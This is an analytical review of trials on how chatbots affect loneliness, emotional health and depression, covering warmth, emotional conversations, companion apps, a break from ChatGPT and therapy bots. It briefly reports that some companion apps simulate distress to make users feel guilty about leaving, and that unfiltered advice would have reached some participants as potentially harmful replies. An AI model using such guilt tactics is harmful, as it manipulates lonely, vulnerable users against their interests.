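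Warmth had no clear average effect on emotional or social health. The difference between warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (−0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10), where positive numbers favour warm chatbots. These intervals practically rule out an average harm from warmth of more than a twentieth of a standard deviation over four weeks at this level of use. They do not rule out an effect common to warm and cold chatbots, or harm to some people offset by benefits to others.

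People who talked about emotional matters for a month ended with worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). This effect is tiny. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had discussed emotional matters would have the worse score about 52% of the time. But people who turn to a chatbot for support would hope for an effect in the opposite direction.

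Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had had only one conversation, to find out whether emotional conversations had done harm or just less good than political ones. The emotional group did no better or worse than these people (0.01 standard deviations, −0.04 to 0.07), while the political group did 0.09 standard deviations better. The researchers therefore suggest that emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something that would have improved their mood.

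The paper reports a gain of 0.09 for the political group, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.25. The interval must be a mistake, because the estimate should lie in the middle of it. The estimate is probably right, because it puts the political group 0.08 ahead of the emotional group, close to the 0.06 found by comparing them directly. The midpoint of the printed interval would put the political group about 0.16 ahead. Given the precision of the neighbouring estimate, the correct interval is probably about 0.04 to 0.14.

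The more serious weakness is that nobody randomly assigned people to a month of conversations or to a single one. The two trials recruited from the same pool of volunteers, but people who sign up for 20 sessions may differ from people who sign up for one. Participants in the month-long trial also had a regular paid activity, which might be good for anyone. Suppose this routine improved everyone's emotional health by 0.09 standard deviations. The trials would have produced the same figures if political conversations had no effect of their own and emotional conversations did harm of about 0.08, cancelling nearly all of the routine's benefit. Only the 0.06 gap between the topics comes from random assignment, and it could mean either that emotional conversations did harm or that they lacked a benefit that political conversations had.

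### Personal advice from a single conversation

Another trial from the UK AI Security Institute suggests a third explanation for the gap. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT at the time. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships with versions of the chatbot whose advice differed in how cautious, concrete and personalized it was. A ninth group talked about hobbies.

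Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 worse (interval 0.03 to 0.15) than people who had discussed hobbies on a combined measure from ten questionnaires about health and well-being. Two to three weeks later, the difference had almost disappeared (−0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). Talking about a problem seems to have made people feel worse for a while, or at least to have improved how they felt less than talking about a hobby did.

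In the month-long trial, participants filled in the final health questionnaires on the last day, after their usual conversation. People in the emotional group, unlike those in the political group, had just discussed a personal difficulty, so the 0.06 gap could be the same kind of passing dip. This is less likely than it first appears, because the month-long trial's questionnaires ask about the past weeks, while some of those that Luettgau and colleagues used ask about mood at that moment. A follow-up survey a few weeks later would have shown whether the gap lasted.

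Luettgau and colleagues also counted the participants who got worse, meaning those who crossed the screening threshold on a two-question measure of depression or anxiety, or whose score rose by at least two points. About 6% to 8% of participants in each condition got worse, whether they had discussed their problems or their hobbies. Because the rates were similar, the deterioration was probably ordinary variation in scores rather than an effect of the advice.

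The advice did seem to influence people. Three-quarters of those who had discussed a problem later reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of those who had discussed hobbies. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following it. These figures are self-reported and may be exaggerated. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed behaviour when money was at stake, in an experiment where people decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity.

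If people in serious trouble do follow a chatbot's advice, the quality of that advice matters most for them. The advice in this trial was rarely bad, but a second model screened every reply and replaced any that it judged harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. The trial is therefore reassuring about a filtered chatbot that people use once, but it provides much less evidence about unfiltered chatbots that people use every night.

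### Were lonely or depressed participants more affected?

Kirk and colleagues examined whether participants' initial mental health predicted how they responded to the chatbots. Those with worse social health at the start found the chatbots less engaging, by 2.9 points for each standard deviation, but were more interested in future AI companionship at the end of the month, by 3.2 points. The researchers list lonelier people among those with "heightened susceptibility".

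As in the ChatGPT trial, everyone in this analysis had used a chatbot, so the result is not evidence of moderation. Lonely people may have been more interested in AI companionship from the start, and the analysis adjusted for this only roughly, by dividing participants into enthusiasts and sceptics.

Other traits predicted attachment better. Separation distress was 11.4 points higher among heavy AI users than among people who had rarely or never used AI, and 6.4 points higher among religious people than among secular people. Luettgau and colleagues also found that religious people were more likely to follow a chatbot's advice, and neither team knows why.

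Kirk and colleagues then formally tested for moderation. They asked whether combining a warm chatbot with emotional topics, the combination most like a companion chatbot, affected people differently depending on their traits. These traits included emotional and social health at the start, which covered depression, anxiety and loneliness. None of the 104 statistical interactions was significant after correction for the number of tests.

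That correction makes the null result weak evidence. Only a fifth of participants had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics, and with 104 tests an interaction must be large to be statistically significant. The trial could reliably detect one only if the effect of combining a warm chatbot with emotional topics changed by about a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of loneliness. This is four times the whole effect of emotional topics on emotional health. Both British trials also recruited from the general population, so they had few participants in the kind of crisis that has led to lawsuits against chatbot companies.

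The paper doesn't separately estimate whether warm chatbots left lonely, depressed or anxious people in worse emotional or social health at the end of the month. The trial could provide a good estimate because Kirk and colleagues assigned warmth at random, measured these traits beforehand and have published their data. Judging by the intervals for the average effects, a single planned test could reliably detect a difference of 0.09 standard deviations in warmth's effect on social health between someone of average loneliness and someone one standard deviation lonelier. For emotional health, the detectable difference is about 0.07.

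## A companion chatbot against a stranger, a diary or a word game

Neither the ChatGPT trial nor the UK trial randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot, so they could not show whether talking to one is better than doing something else. Three other teams made that comparison, and their results seem to conflict. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia had students text a fellow student, text a chatbot or keep a short diary for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, according to the university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no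 difference in loneliness between people who talked to the companion chatbot Replika and people who played word games.

| | De Freitas and colleagues, one session | De Freitas and colleagues, one week | Li and colleagues | Guingrich and Graziano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 227 adults | 676 adults | 296 first-semester students | 155 adults |
| Duration | 15 minutes | 15 minutes a day for 7 days | At least one message a day for 14 days | 10 minutes a day for 21 days |
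| Comparison | Another person, YouTube or doing nothing | Answering the questions only | A fellow student or a one-sentence diary | Word games |
| Loneliness measure | Three UCLA questions about the present moment | The same | UCLA scale before and on day 15 | 20-item UCLA scale on days 1, 7, 14 and 21 |
| Result for the chatbot | 6.8 points lower out of 100 (0.25 standard deviations) | 5.9 points lower after a session (0.20) | About 2% lower, like the diary | No significant difference from word games |

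### Fifteen minutes of company

De Freitas and colleagues ran the single-session experiment in 2023 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for paid online tasks. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among people who talked to the chatbot, 7.1 among those who talked to another participant and 3.1 among those who watched YouTube. It rose by 4.9 points in the last group, who had to sit for 15 minutes without a device, a pet or company.

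The next table gives the chatbot's advantage over each alternative. The intervals follow from the published test statistics.

| Chatbot compared with | Extra fall in loneliness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 11.7 points | 6.9 to 16.5 |
| YouTube | 3.7 points | −1.0 to 8.4 |
| Another person | −0.4 points | −6.9 to 6.2 |

Fifteen minutes with the chatbot looks very effective compared with sitting alone, but unremarkable compared with talking to a stranger. The claim that the chatbot matched a human is also weaker than it sounds, because only 54 people talked to the chatbot and 46 to a person, and the confidence interval is so wide that the human conversation could have been twice as effective. The chatbot's advantage over YouTube could also be due to chance, even though loneliness fell significantly with the chatbot and not with YouTube. De Freitas and colleagues excluded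 about half of their 601 recruits, mostly for misreading a question about the survey, but got similar results with them included.

Another group talked to a chatbot that posed as a person. Loneliness fell by 9.9 points among the 32 people who believed it was a person, the largest fall in any group. But the analysis excluded the 63% of the group who realized it was a chatbot, and people who were enjoying the conversation may have been more inclined to believe they were talking to a person.

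Later experiments give better evidence that the relief is real. De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots that ran on the same model with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and 2.1 points with a formal assistant, and it barely changed with a chatbot that could only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. People rated how "heard" they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant. The assistant was instructed to avoid personal interaction, so it was probably colder than the assistants most people use.

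People asked about loneliness both before and after a chat may also guess what answer the researchers want. In another experiment, with 713 people, De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked only afterwards, and those who had talked to the companion scored 11.3 points lower on loneliness than those who had talked to the limited chatbot. De Freitas (2026) reports in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the companion also relieved loneliness more than journaling did.

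### How relief can leave no trace

In the week-long experiment, 314 people talked to a companion chatbot every day and rated their loneliness before and after each session, while a control group of 362 rated theirs once a day without talking to a chatbot. The chatbot users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after. De Freitas and colleagues found that the chatbot users were less lonely after their sessions than the control group was.

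Scores taken before each session are a better test of whether the benefit lasts, because a day has passed since the previous session. In the working paper, the control group averaged 35.1 across days 2, 3 and 5. People who were about to talk to the chatbot were no less lonely than this group, which had no chatbot.

Suppose each session lowers loneliness by r points, and a fraction k of the relief is left the next day. After many sessions, a person's loneliness before the next one would be lower than it would have been without the chatbot by

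lasting relief = r·k / (1 − k)

With r at 5.9 points, the lasting relief is 5.9 points if half of the relief lasts overnight (k = 0.5), 0.7 points if a tenth does, and zero if none does. The experiment's scores fit best with a k close to zero, but a small lasting benefit is still possible because the difference between two groups of this size has a standard error of about 2 points.

De Freitas now describes the relief as acute and writes that it did not accumulate across sessions. The abstract of the published *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) likewise refers to "momentary reductions in loneliness". Someone could therefore feel better after each conversation with a chatbot without becoming less lonely over time. In the UK trial, even the momentary mood benefit of a warm chatbot shrank over the month.

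The results also depend on the questions people are asked. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt at that moment, while the full UCLA scale measures how often they feel alone or left out. Someone who feels alone all day except for 15 minutes with a chatbot can truthfully report less loneliness on the first measure and no change on the second.

### Texting a fellow student

Li and colleagues chose first-semester students because many had just left their friends and families. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student on Discord, a messaging app. Another texted Sam, a chatbot instructed to listen, show empathy and be a supportive friend. The rest kept a diary of one sentence a day. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the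 other groups.

Few of these students were very lonely. If a typical student began near 2 ("rarely") on the 1-to-4 scale, the falls were about 0.18 and 0.04 points. If each group had 100 students, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of .8 between the first and last scores, the standard error of a difference between groups would be about 0.04. The peer's advantage of 0.14 over both the diary and Sam would then be well beyond chance. But the trial could have missed an advantage of 0.08 points for Sam over the diary, which is more than half of the peer's advantage.

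Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary, but two weeks of chatting did not reduce their loneliness. Both De Freitas and colleagues and Li and colleagues found relief around the time of a conversation, and neither found that it accumulated over repeated conversations. Their results differ on human conversation. It seemed no better than a chatbot in the study by De Freitas and colleagues, where participants spent 15 minutes with an anonymous worker on a website. It seemed clearly better in the study by Li and colleagues, where students talked with someone on the same campus for two weeks.

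De Freitas objects that the student pairs had met face to face before they began texting. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) also lists this as a caveat, because the meeting may have created trust that Sam could not match. The objection to calling the partner a stranger is fair. The students could also hope to gain a friend, and a third of them exchanged contact details. A university deciding whether to pair up its new students need not worry about this, since it could introduce them the same way. But to find out whether a person's messages help more than a chatbot's, researchers would need pairs who never meet.

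De Freitas also considers it unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, it would be an unfair stand-in for a companion chatbot. Li tells Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania gave Sam a memory, so that it could return to a barbecue that a student had mentioned days before. This answers the objection unless the memory worked badly. In the UK trial, giving chatbots a memory made little difference to most outcomes anyway.

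Sam did poorly even though it showed more empathy than the human partners did. Li and colleagues measured empathy by having a language model rate about 2,000 daily conversations. The students showed less empathy to Sam than to each other. Li suspects that people feel less lonely when they can also give support, but the experiment did not test this. A homesick student gives a partner something to sympathize with, but Sam had no troubles of its own. Inventing troubles for Sam could backfire. De Freitas describes companion apps that simulate distress to make users feel guilty about leaving.

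The chat rooms stayed open for another week after the two weeks ended. Li told Hepburn that 33% of the students with a human partner carried on, compared with 14% of those with the chatbot, Sam, and 3% of the diary writers.

### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano recruited 183 adults through Prolific and randomly assigned them to talk to Replika or play *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. Participants sent screenshots as proof, and the 155 who finished did their task on 6.6 days a week on average, so the results can't be explained by the chatbot group hardly using the chatbot.

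The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or on a social health scale covering friendships, belonging and support. But with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a comparison of final scores would reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. On the assumptions above, the benefit of texting a fellow student was about 0.3 standard deviations. This trial would probably have missed an effect of that size, whether Replika had made people more lonely or less.

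Replika users reported a greater wish for company than the word-game players after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not after three. If a chatbot satisfied people's need for company, their wish for company should have fallen. Perhaps the conversations reminded people that they lacked company, or the games distracted players from wanting it.

A month after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. So most people do not keep using a companion chatbot merely because someone paid them to try it. The result is less reassuring about people who seek one out, because Guingrich and Graziano assigned Replika to people whether or not they wanted a companion.

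### Four weeks with no control group

In *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 176 South Korean students to talk to Luda Lee, a chatbot with the persona of a 22-year-old student, at least three times a week for four weeks. They excluded applicants with suicidal thoughts, so the results do not cover the people at greatest risk.

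| Scale | Start | Week 4 | Korean students in earlier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (UCLA) | 27.97 | 26.39 | 21.46 |
| Social anxiety (Liebowitz) | 25.30 | 23.20 | 19.23 |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 4.49 | 4.66 | 6.14 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 3.23 | 3.16 | 4.41 |

Loneliness and social anxiety fell significantly, each by about 0.15 standard deviations, while depression and general anxiety did not change. Every participant used the chatbot, so nobody knows what would have happened to their scores without it.

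Regression to the mean could account for much of the improvement. The participants began 6.5 points lonelier than students in general. If scores four weeks apart correlate at .8, and the volunteers would otherwise resemble other students, regression alone would lower their average loneliness by about 1.3 points, compared with the observed fall of 1.6. By the same calculation, regression would account for 1.2 points of the 2.1-point improvement in social anxiety. These estimates would be smaller if persistently lonely and shy students are more likely to volunteer for a chatbot study.

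Answering the same questions repeatedly can lower scores too. In the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness fell by about 1.4 points a day in the control group, which only filled in the questionnaire. Over the week, this adds up to more than the drop after a single chatbot session. Without a control group, researchers could easily have credited the chatbot with the whole decline among its users.

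Without a control group, the finding on social anxiety is also hard to reconcile with Hu's survey, which linked feeling supported by chatbots to more social anxiety later. Talking to Luda may have given shy students some practice, or they may have settled into the semester, since the study ran from September to October.

Students who confided more in Luda were less lonely at the end than others who had started out equally lonely. This is the reverse of the pattern among Character.AI users who came for companionship. But Kim and colleagues measured confiding only at the end, and students who were already feeling better may have found it easier to open up.

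Before-and-after figures are common in this field. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a review of studies of older people, calculated effects from the change within the group that used the technology. Loneliness fell in all ten studies that measured it, by between 0.02 and 0.96 standard deviations. These effect sizes leave out comparison groups, so they don't measure whether users improved more than people in those groups.

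### Did lonelier people respond differently?

In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people who were lonelier beforehand felt relief after using the chatbot, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. This doesn't show whether initial loneliness changed the chatbot's effect, and the main text of the working paper doesn't test loneliness, depression or anxiety as moderators. Simply comparing the drop in loneliness between lonelier and less lonely users would be misleading, because of regression to the mean and because low scores have little room to fall. A fair test would check whether the difference in effect between the companion and the limited chatbot grows with initial loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues could run this test on their published data, which cover 1,381 randomly assigned people.

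Li told Hepburn that nobody yet knows which people benefit from social chatbots, and suggested that those with hardly any social network might. Her own trial could provide little evidence about them. Under the assumptions above, it could reliably detect moderation by initial loneliness only if Sam's effect changed by at least about 0.12 points per standard deviation, nearly the whole advantage of a human partner.

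Guingrich and Graziano used an algorithm to sort the 78 Replika users into a vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on loneliness, social health, self-esteem, neuroticism and number of mental health conditions. The vulnerable group did not report a greater impact on their relationships. However, the comparison used the size of the perceived impact, whether good or bad. If Replika had harmed every vulnerable user's friendships and helped everyone else's by the same amount, the two groups would have scored the same. The comparison also did not use loneliness as an outcome, and with so few people it would have missed anything but a large difference.

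In this trial, people who wanted company more at the start were more likely to see Replika as humanlike (a correlation of .40), whereas lonelier people were not (.03). Those who saw it as humanlike reported more positive effects on their relationships, although their social health scores were no different. People with more mental health problems also saw Replika as more humanlike in one statistical model, but that model fitted 20 predictors to 78 people, and the link disappeared in a stricter model.

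Experiments that recruit only very lonely people come closer to studying the group of most concern. Hedrih (2025) reports in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* that Chinese students with severe loneliness became less lonely over one, three and five months of using Replika. If the result holds up, the benefit lasted longer than any found in the experiments above. But it would not show that loneliness moderates the effect, because all of the students were lonely.

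### What people would otherwise have done

A much larger experiment compared chatbot use with ordinary life. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a CESifo working paper on 12,365 French adults. Half of them had personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days, and the rest went about their normal lives. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and slightly more depressed than the others. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family, as displacement predicts.

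This is stronger evidence of average harm than the smaller trials provide, since they could easily have missed it. It is weak evidence of how serious the harm is, because in an experiment of this size even a difference of 0.04 standard deviations would be statistically significant. Comparing chatbot use with ordinary life also doesn't isolate the effect of the chatbot. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggests that the conversations may have prolonged rumination. A month of writing about personal troubles in a diary might do the same. Li and colleagues controlled for part of this with a diary group, and their chatbot group did no worse.

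The right comparison depends on what a person would do without the chatbot. Someone who already uses one daily is choosing whether to give it up. For new users, Li and colleagues' figures illustrate how isolation could moderate the effect even if everyone responds to a chatbot in the same way. Suppose chatting with Sam lowers anyone's loneliness by 2%, and texting a peer lowers it by 9%. A sociable student who texts Sam instead of a classmate ends up about 7% lonelier than she would have been. A student with no one to text, who would otherwise have written in a diary, is no worse off for using Sam.

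Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, suggests that companion chatbots could be valuable for isolated older people, who have fewer chances to meet others than students do. This holds only if they would otherwise have stayed alone. A new student with no friends in September may well have some by November. If evenings with a chatbot delay that, he has more to lose than a student who already has a classmate to text.

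## Two weeks without AI assistants

The French experiment asked people to add AI conversations to their lives. In the summer of 2026, Zhao and colleagues instead paid Americans who already used ChatGPT every day to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day, as Dolan (2026) reports in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*.

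Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. About 85% said they used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of their past chats were about relationships or personal reflection. If they became less lonely without AI, an assistant can displace human contact even when people don't use it for company.

### Stopping is not the reverse of starting

Dora Zhao, who led the trial, told Dolan that many researchers had already studied what happens when people start using AI. She wanted to know the effects of sustained use. People who don't use AI are also becoming scarce, so trials that introduce it to newcomers will get harder to run.

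A trial with newcomers compares starting to use AI with not starting, and it may end before anyone's habits have changed. A deactivation trial, in which regular users stop temporarily, compares pausing with carrying on. It can reveal the effects of habits that took years to form, but a pause may not undo those effects. Suppose a man stopped asking his brother for help with his computer two years ago. When ChatGPT is blocked, he may ring his brother again, or he may find that they have drifted apart. If they have, AI could have done him considerable harm, yet two weeks without it would leave him just as lonely. A pause also causes problems, such as late work, that someone who had never used AI would not have.

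The design comes from research on social media. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), more than 35,000 people stopped using one of the two platforms for either six weeks or one week before the 2020 American election. The one-week group served as the comparison, so that everyone would feel part of the same kind of study. This makes it less likely that the groups will drop out at different rates, or that one group will give the answers it thinks the researchers want. Allcott and colleagues also found that standard non-experimental methods gave estimates that were biased in unpredictable directions, so the surveys of chatbot users may be biased too.

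Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users on Prolific. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, use Chrome as their main browser and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of the 1,250 who qualified, 625 took part. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. People assigned to two weeks without AI earned an $80 bonus if they completed them, and people assigned to one day earned $5.71 if they completed it. The researchers therefore assigned the number of days without AI, but participants had chosen how much to use it beforehand.

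### Less lonely, but in no better mood

At the end of the two weeks, people on the long break were 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than people who had stopped for a day (p = 0.03). The p-value implies a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.19. If scores on the full UCLA scale, which runs from 20 to 80, have a standard deviation of about 10, the difference is about one point, equivalent to changing one of the twenty answers by one step.

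Participants on the long break also saw more people in person, spent more time socializing and reported more social support. Their emotional state and general well-being did not improve significantly. Two weeks later, 442 people answered another survey. The table gives the differences between the groups in standard deviations, with intervals calculated from the published p-values.

| | End of the break | Two weeks later | 95% interval two weeks later |
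|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.03 |
| Emotional state | Not significant | 0.08 (not significant) | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| General well-being | Not significant | 0.07 (not significant) | −0.06 to 0.19 |
| Feeling competent | Not significant | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| Feeling in control of one's life | Not significant | 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.34 |

The estimate for loneliness was larger at the follow-up, but the two intervals overlap heavily, so this doesn't show that the benefit grew. The null results also don't show that a break leaves people's mood unchanged. Allcott and colleagues needed a huge sample to find that giving up Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and an improvement of that size is well within the interval for emotional state here.

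It is unclear why the fall in loneliness lasted. People in the long-break group reported using AI less at the follow-up, so they may have partly continued the break. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use between the groups was not significant, but the records are too imprecise to show that the self-reports were wrong. Another possibility is that people stayed in touch with some of those they had reconnected with during the break.

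### Asking ChatGPT instead of a colleague

When Zhao and colleagues asked people on the long break how their social lives had changed, some said they had turned to other people for help they would normally have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, and 8.5% felt more present or genuine in conversation. The question invited people to look for changes, and the percentages cover only the long-break group, so these answers are more useful as examples of how displacement might work than as measures of how often it happens.

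The researchers also ran an exploratory mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They looked at time spent socializing one week into the break and loneliness at the end of it:

effect through socializing = (effect of the break on socializing) × (link between socializing and later loneliness)

A separate model did the same for satisfaction with social life. The results fit the idea that people became less lonely because they socialized more, but random assignment supports only the first term in the product, the effect of the break on socializing, because nobody was assigned to socialize. If a woman's sister happened to visit in the first week, she would socialize more and probably end the two weeks less lonely, with or without ChatGPT. The models adjusted for scores before the break, but loneliness could have fallen within the first few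 days and made people more willing to go out. The two results also can't be added together, because the models were separate and people who spend more time with friends tend to be more satisfied with their social lives.

Two other studies make the practical explanation more plausible. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 office workers to imagine doing various tasks with or without AI and rate how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help. On a five-point scale, ratings were 0.24 points lower with AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points) and not significant for looking things up (0.12) or seeking reassurance about a piece of work (0.17).

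Workers were also 0.31 points less willing to ask for help if they used AI privately than if colleagues could see the conversation. If half of the AI scenarios were private, this implies a drop of about 0.39 points with private AI and 0.09 with shared AI. Workers reported what they would do in imagined situations, which people often misjudge. But the results suggest that an employer could keep much of the contact without giving up AI.

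Chow and colleagues describe ordinary employees as more vulnerable than managers because the employees were less willing to ask for help in the scenarios with AI. This comparison doesn't test for moderation because it leaves out the scenarios without AI. The finding that socially anxious workers were no less willing to ask for help doesn't test for moderation either.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten heavy users in South Korea kept diaries during four working days without AI. They had come to see asking other people as a burden, and one feared seeming to pester others with questions that a quick search would answer. Some asked anyway, and two found people more helpful than AI. The participants were also frustrated and put off tasks, and one had to consider working overtime. A loneliness scale would not measure these problems, and Zhao and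 colleagues themselves do not recommend giving up AI altogether.

### Expectations, money and missing answers

Participants knew how long their break was. Those who went two weeks without ChatGPT may have wanted to believe that it did them good, which could bias their self-reports of loneliness and contact with others. Giving the comparison group a one-day break reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The best evidence against the bias is that participants did not report being significantly happier or more satisfied, as they probably would have if they were trying to please the researchers. That argument fails if they expected a break from AI to help their social lives in particular.

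The French experiment in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik) seems to provide independent support, because adding AI made people lonelier and removing it made them less lonely. But participants in both trials knew what they had been asked to do, so a widespread belief that AI makes people lonely would push both results in the same direction.

The extra $74 paid to people on the long break is a less serious worry. If the money cheered them up, it should have improved their mood at least as much as it reduced their loneliness.

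Dropout is a bigger problem because it differed between the groups, which the one-day break was meant to prevent. By the end, 14% of the long-break group had left, compared with 26% of the one-day group, who had much less to gain by staying. If the people who left the one-day group were becoming less lonely, their absence would make the long break look better than it was. For dropout alone to explain the whole difference, these people would have had to end up about 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than similar people who stayed, assuming the long-break dropouts were typical of their group. That is a large gap, so dropout probably explains at most part of the result. At the follow-up, 24% of the long-break group and 34% of the one-day group were missing.

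The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. Zhao and colleagues had planned for an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. They had four main kinds of outcome. If the break had affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, there would still have been about an 11% chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower. The follow-up result was only just significant after a correction for multiple tests, and it comes from many of the same people. The main analysis departed from the preregistered plan by using every survey instead of only the first and last. An analysis closer to the plan gave estimates of similar size.

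Among those who finished, 81% of the long-break group complied fully, though the extension could not detect someone using a different company's assistant on a phone. Noncompliance would usually make the estimated effect too small. OpenAI helped to pay the participants but had no role in the design or analysis, and the result does not favor its product.

A modest average benefit is still the most likely explanation.

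### Who benefited most from the break?

The main paper tests whether the fall in loneliness depended on the age of a person's ChatGPT account or the time they spent using AI each day. Loneliness fell more among people with older accounts (an interaction of −0.109, p = 0.021). If this is the change per standard deviation of account age, loneliness fell by about 0.21 standard deviations among people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average, and hardly changed among those whose accounts were one standard deviation newer than average.

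Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time. That is plausible, but people were not randomly assigned to open accounts in 2023. Early adopters may differ from later users in age or occupation, or have more colleagues to turn to when the software is unavailable.

The estimated benefit of the break barely varied with daily use (0.002, p = 0.965). But the 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.09, so the benefit could have been nearly twice as large for someone one standard deviation above average in daily use. It is therefore unclear whether heavy users would gain more from a break. The trial included only people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

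The paper reports no test of whether the effect differed for people who were lonelier, more depressed or more anxious at the start, or for people who used AI socially, as about four-fifths of participants had at some point. The researchers measured loneliness before assigning the breaks, so they could test it as a moderator. But if that test were as precise as the other two, it could reliably detect a difference only if the effect changed by at least about 0.13 standard deviations for each standard deviation of initial loneliness. This means the break would have to help a lonely person more than twice as much as an average one. Depression and anxiety would be harder to test, because the trial's main outcomes did not include a clinical questionnaire for either.

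Isolated people might gain less than others from a break from AI assistants, since they have little human company for AI to displace and could lose its practical help.

### People who rely on a chatbot for support

The payment rule probably kept out many of the people for whom a break would be hardest. A woman who talks to ChatGPT every night because she has nobody else might refuse to give it up for $40 a week, which would exclude her from the study. Some of those who accepted may already have wanted to cut down. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the same limit on their own findings.

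Evidence about people who lose an AI companion against their will is more worrying, though less rigorous. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied what people wrote on Reddit when platforms withdrew or changed AI companions. Across 19 such events, the odds that a post or comment expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% at the start of the disruption, and the odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%. Stress rose by 5.8%, then faded at a rate that would cancel the increase in about 15 days. Suicidal expression and loneliness increased more after changes that cut off or severely restricted the relationship than after milder changes.

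These figures describe posts, and upset users may post more than contented ones, so the odds of a distressed post can rise even if no individual feels worse. Do and colleagues also included only events that had provoked documented complaints, except where a companion disappeared entirely, and this selection made increases in distress more likely. A sudden loss with no return date is also very different from a paid break that everyone knows will end in two weeks.

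Choosing to stop may also matter. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of online communities devoted to AI companions, found that users who ended the relationship themselves felt more closure. They may have been readier to leave, so this does not show that choosing the ending made it easier. Every participant in the ChatGPT trial had also agreed to stop, so their small benefit is no reason to expect that cutting off a lonely person who depends on a chatbot would help.

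## Therapy chatbots for people with depression or anxiety

Most of the trials so far recruited students, chatbot users or the general public. Trials of therapy chatbots recruit people who already have symptoms, and on average those given the chatbot end up less depressed than similar people who aren't. Because every participant has symptoms, these trials can show whether a chatbot helps or harms depressed people (b + d in the regression equation for moderation), but not whether it affects them differently from people without symptoms (d).

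### The Therabot trial

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College trained on expert-written dialogues in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy. They recruited 210 American adults through online advertisements and randomly gave 106 the app. The other 104 joined a waiting list and got it eight weeks later. Therabot prompted users to talk to it every day for four weeks, and they could then use it as they wished for another four.

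Participants had symptoms of major depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes them as diagnosed, but they qualified through questionnaires, according to the registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* notes that the high-risk group did not have an established eating disorder.

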